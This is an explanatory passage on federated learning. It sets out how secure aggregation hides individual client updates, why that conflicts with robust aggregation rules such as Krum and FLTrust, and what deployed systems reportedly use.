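All these tests let the server read every update, which secure aggregation prevents. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 5, 2 and 8, and their pairs agree on 40, 7 and 25. They send 5 + 40 + 7 = 52, 2 − 40 + 25 = −13 and 8 − 7 − 25 = −24. The server adds these to get the correct total, 15, but learns none of the three values.

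*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists inspecting individual updates among the ways a server could act as an adversary, and notes that a server can do this only without secure aggregation. Krum, FLTrust and centred clipping all require the server to inspect individual updates, while plain averaging needs only their total.

Even the simple cap on length is hard to enforce. Honest phones can shorten their own updates, but a malicious phone can skip that step without the server seeing it. The phone would have to supply a cryptographic proof that its update is short enough, which adds computation to the otherwise lightweight defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues favour.

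The server could instead form groups, add up each group's updates securely and compare the group averages, much as bucketing does. Larger groups protect privacy better but are easier to corrupt. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and random groups of ten, an average of 6.7 of the ten groups would contain an attacker, so a robust rule would no longer have a majority of honest groups.

Committees of clients can run some robust rules on secret shares, and trusted hardware can run them inside an enclave, with the overheads described earlier. Neither approach solves Krum's privacy problem, because the broadcast model still reveals one client's complete update.

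### What deployed systems use

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated-learning applications used in practice, and named Gboard, Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank as deployed examples. Mozaffari and colleagues repeated the claim about averaging in 2024, but the two papers share an author, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Smaller or newer systems may use other rules. Averaging suits a large operator because it takes little computation and works with secure aggregation.

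All the failures of a single update or reference described so far happened in experiments. Mouri and colleagues outline a hypothetical attack on a system like Gboard, but the real Android malware they cite as precedent, such as Triada and Joker, did not target federated learning. An application that averages its updates has no selected client or root dataset that could fail, so its safety record is weak evidence of how Krum or FLTrust would perform if they replaced averaging.

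A successful attack might also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78% to 82% with one. The operator has no model trained without the attack to compare it with, and may conclude that the task is too hard for the model to do better.
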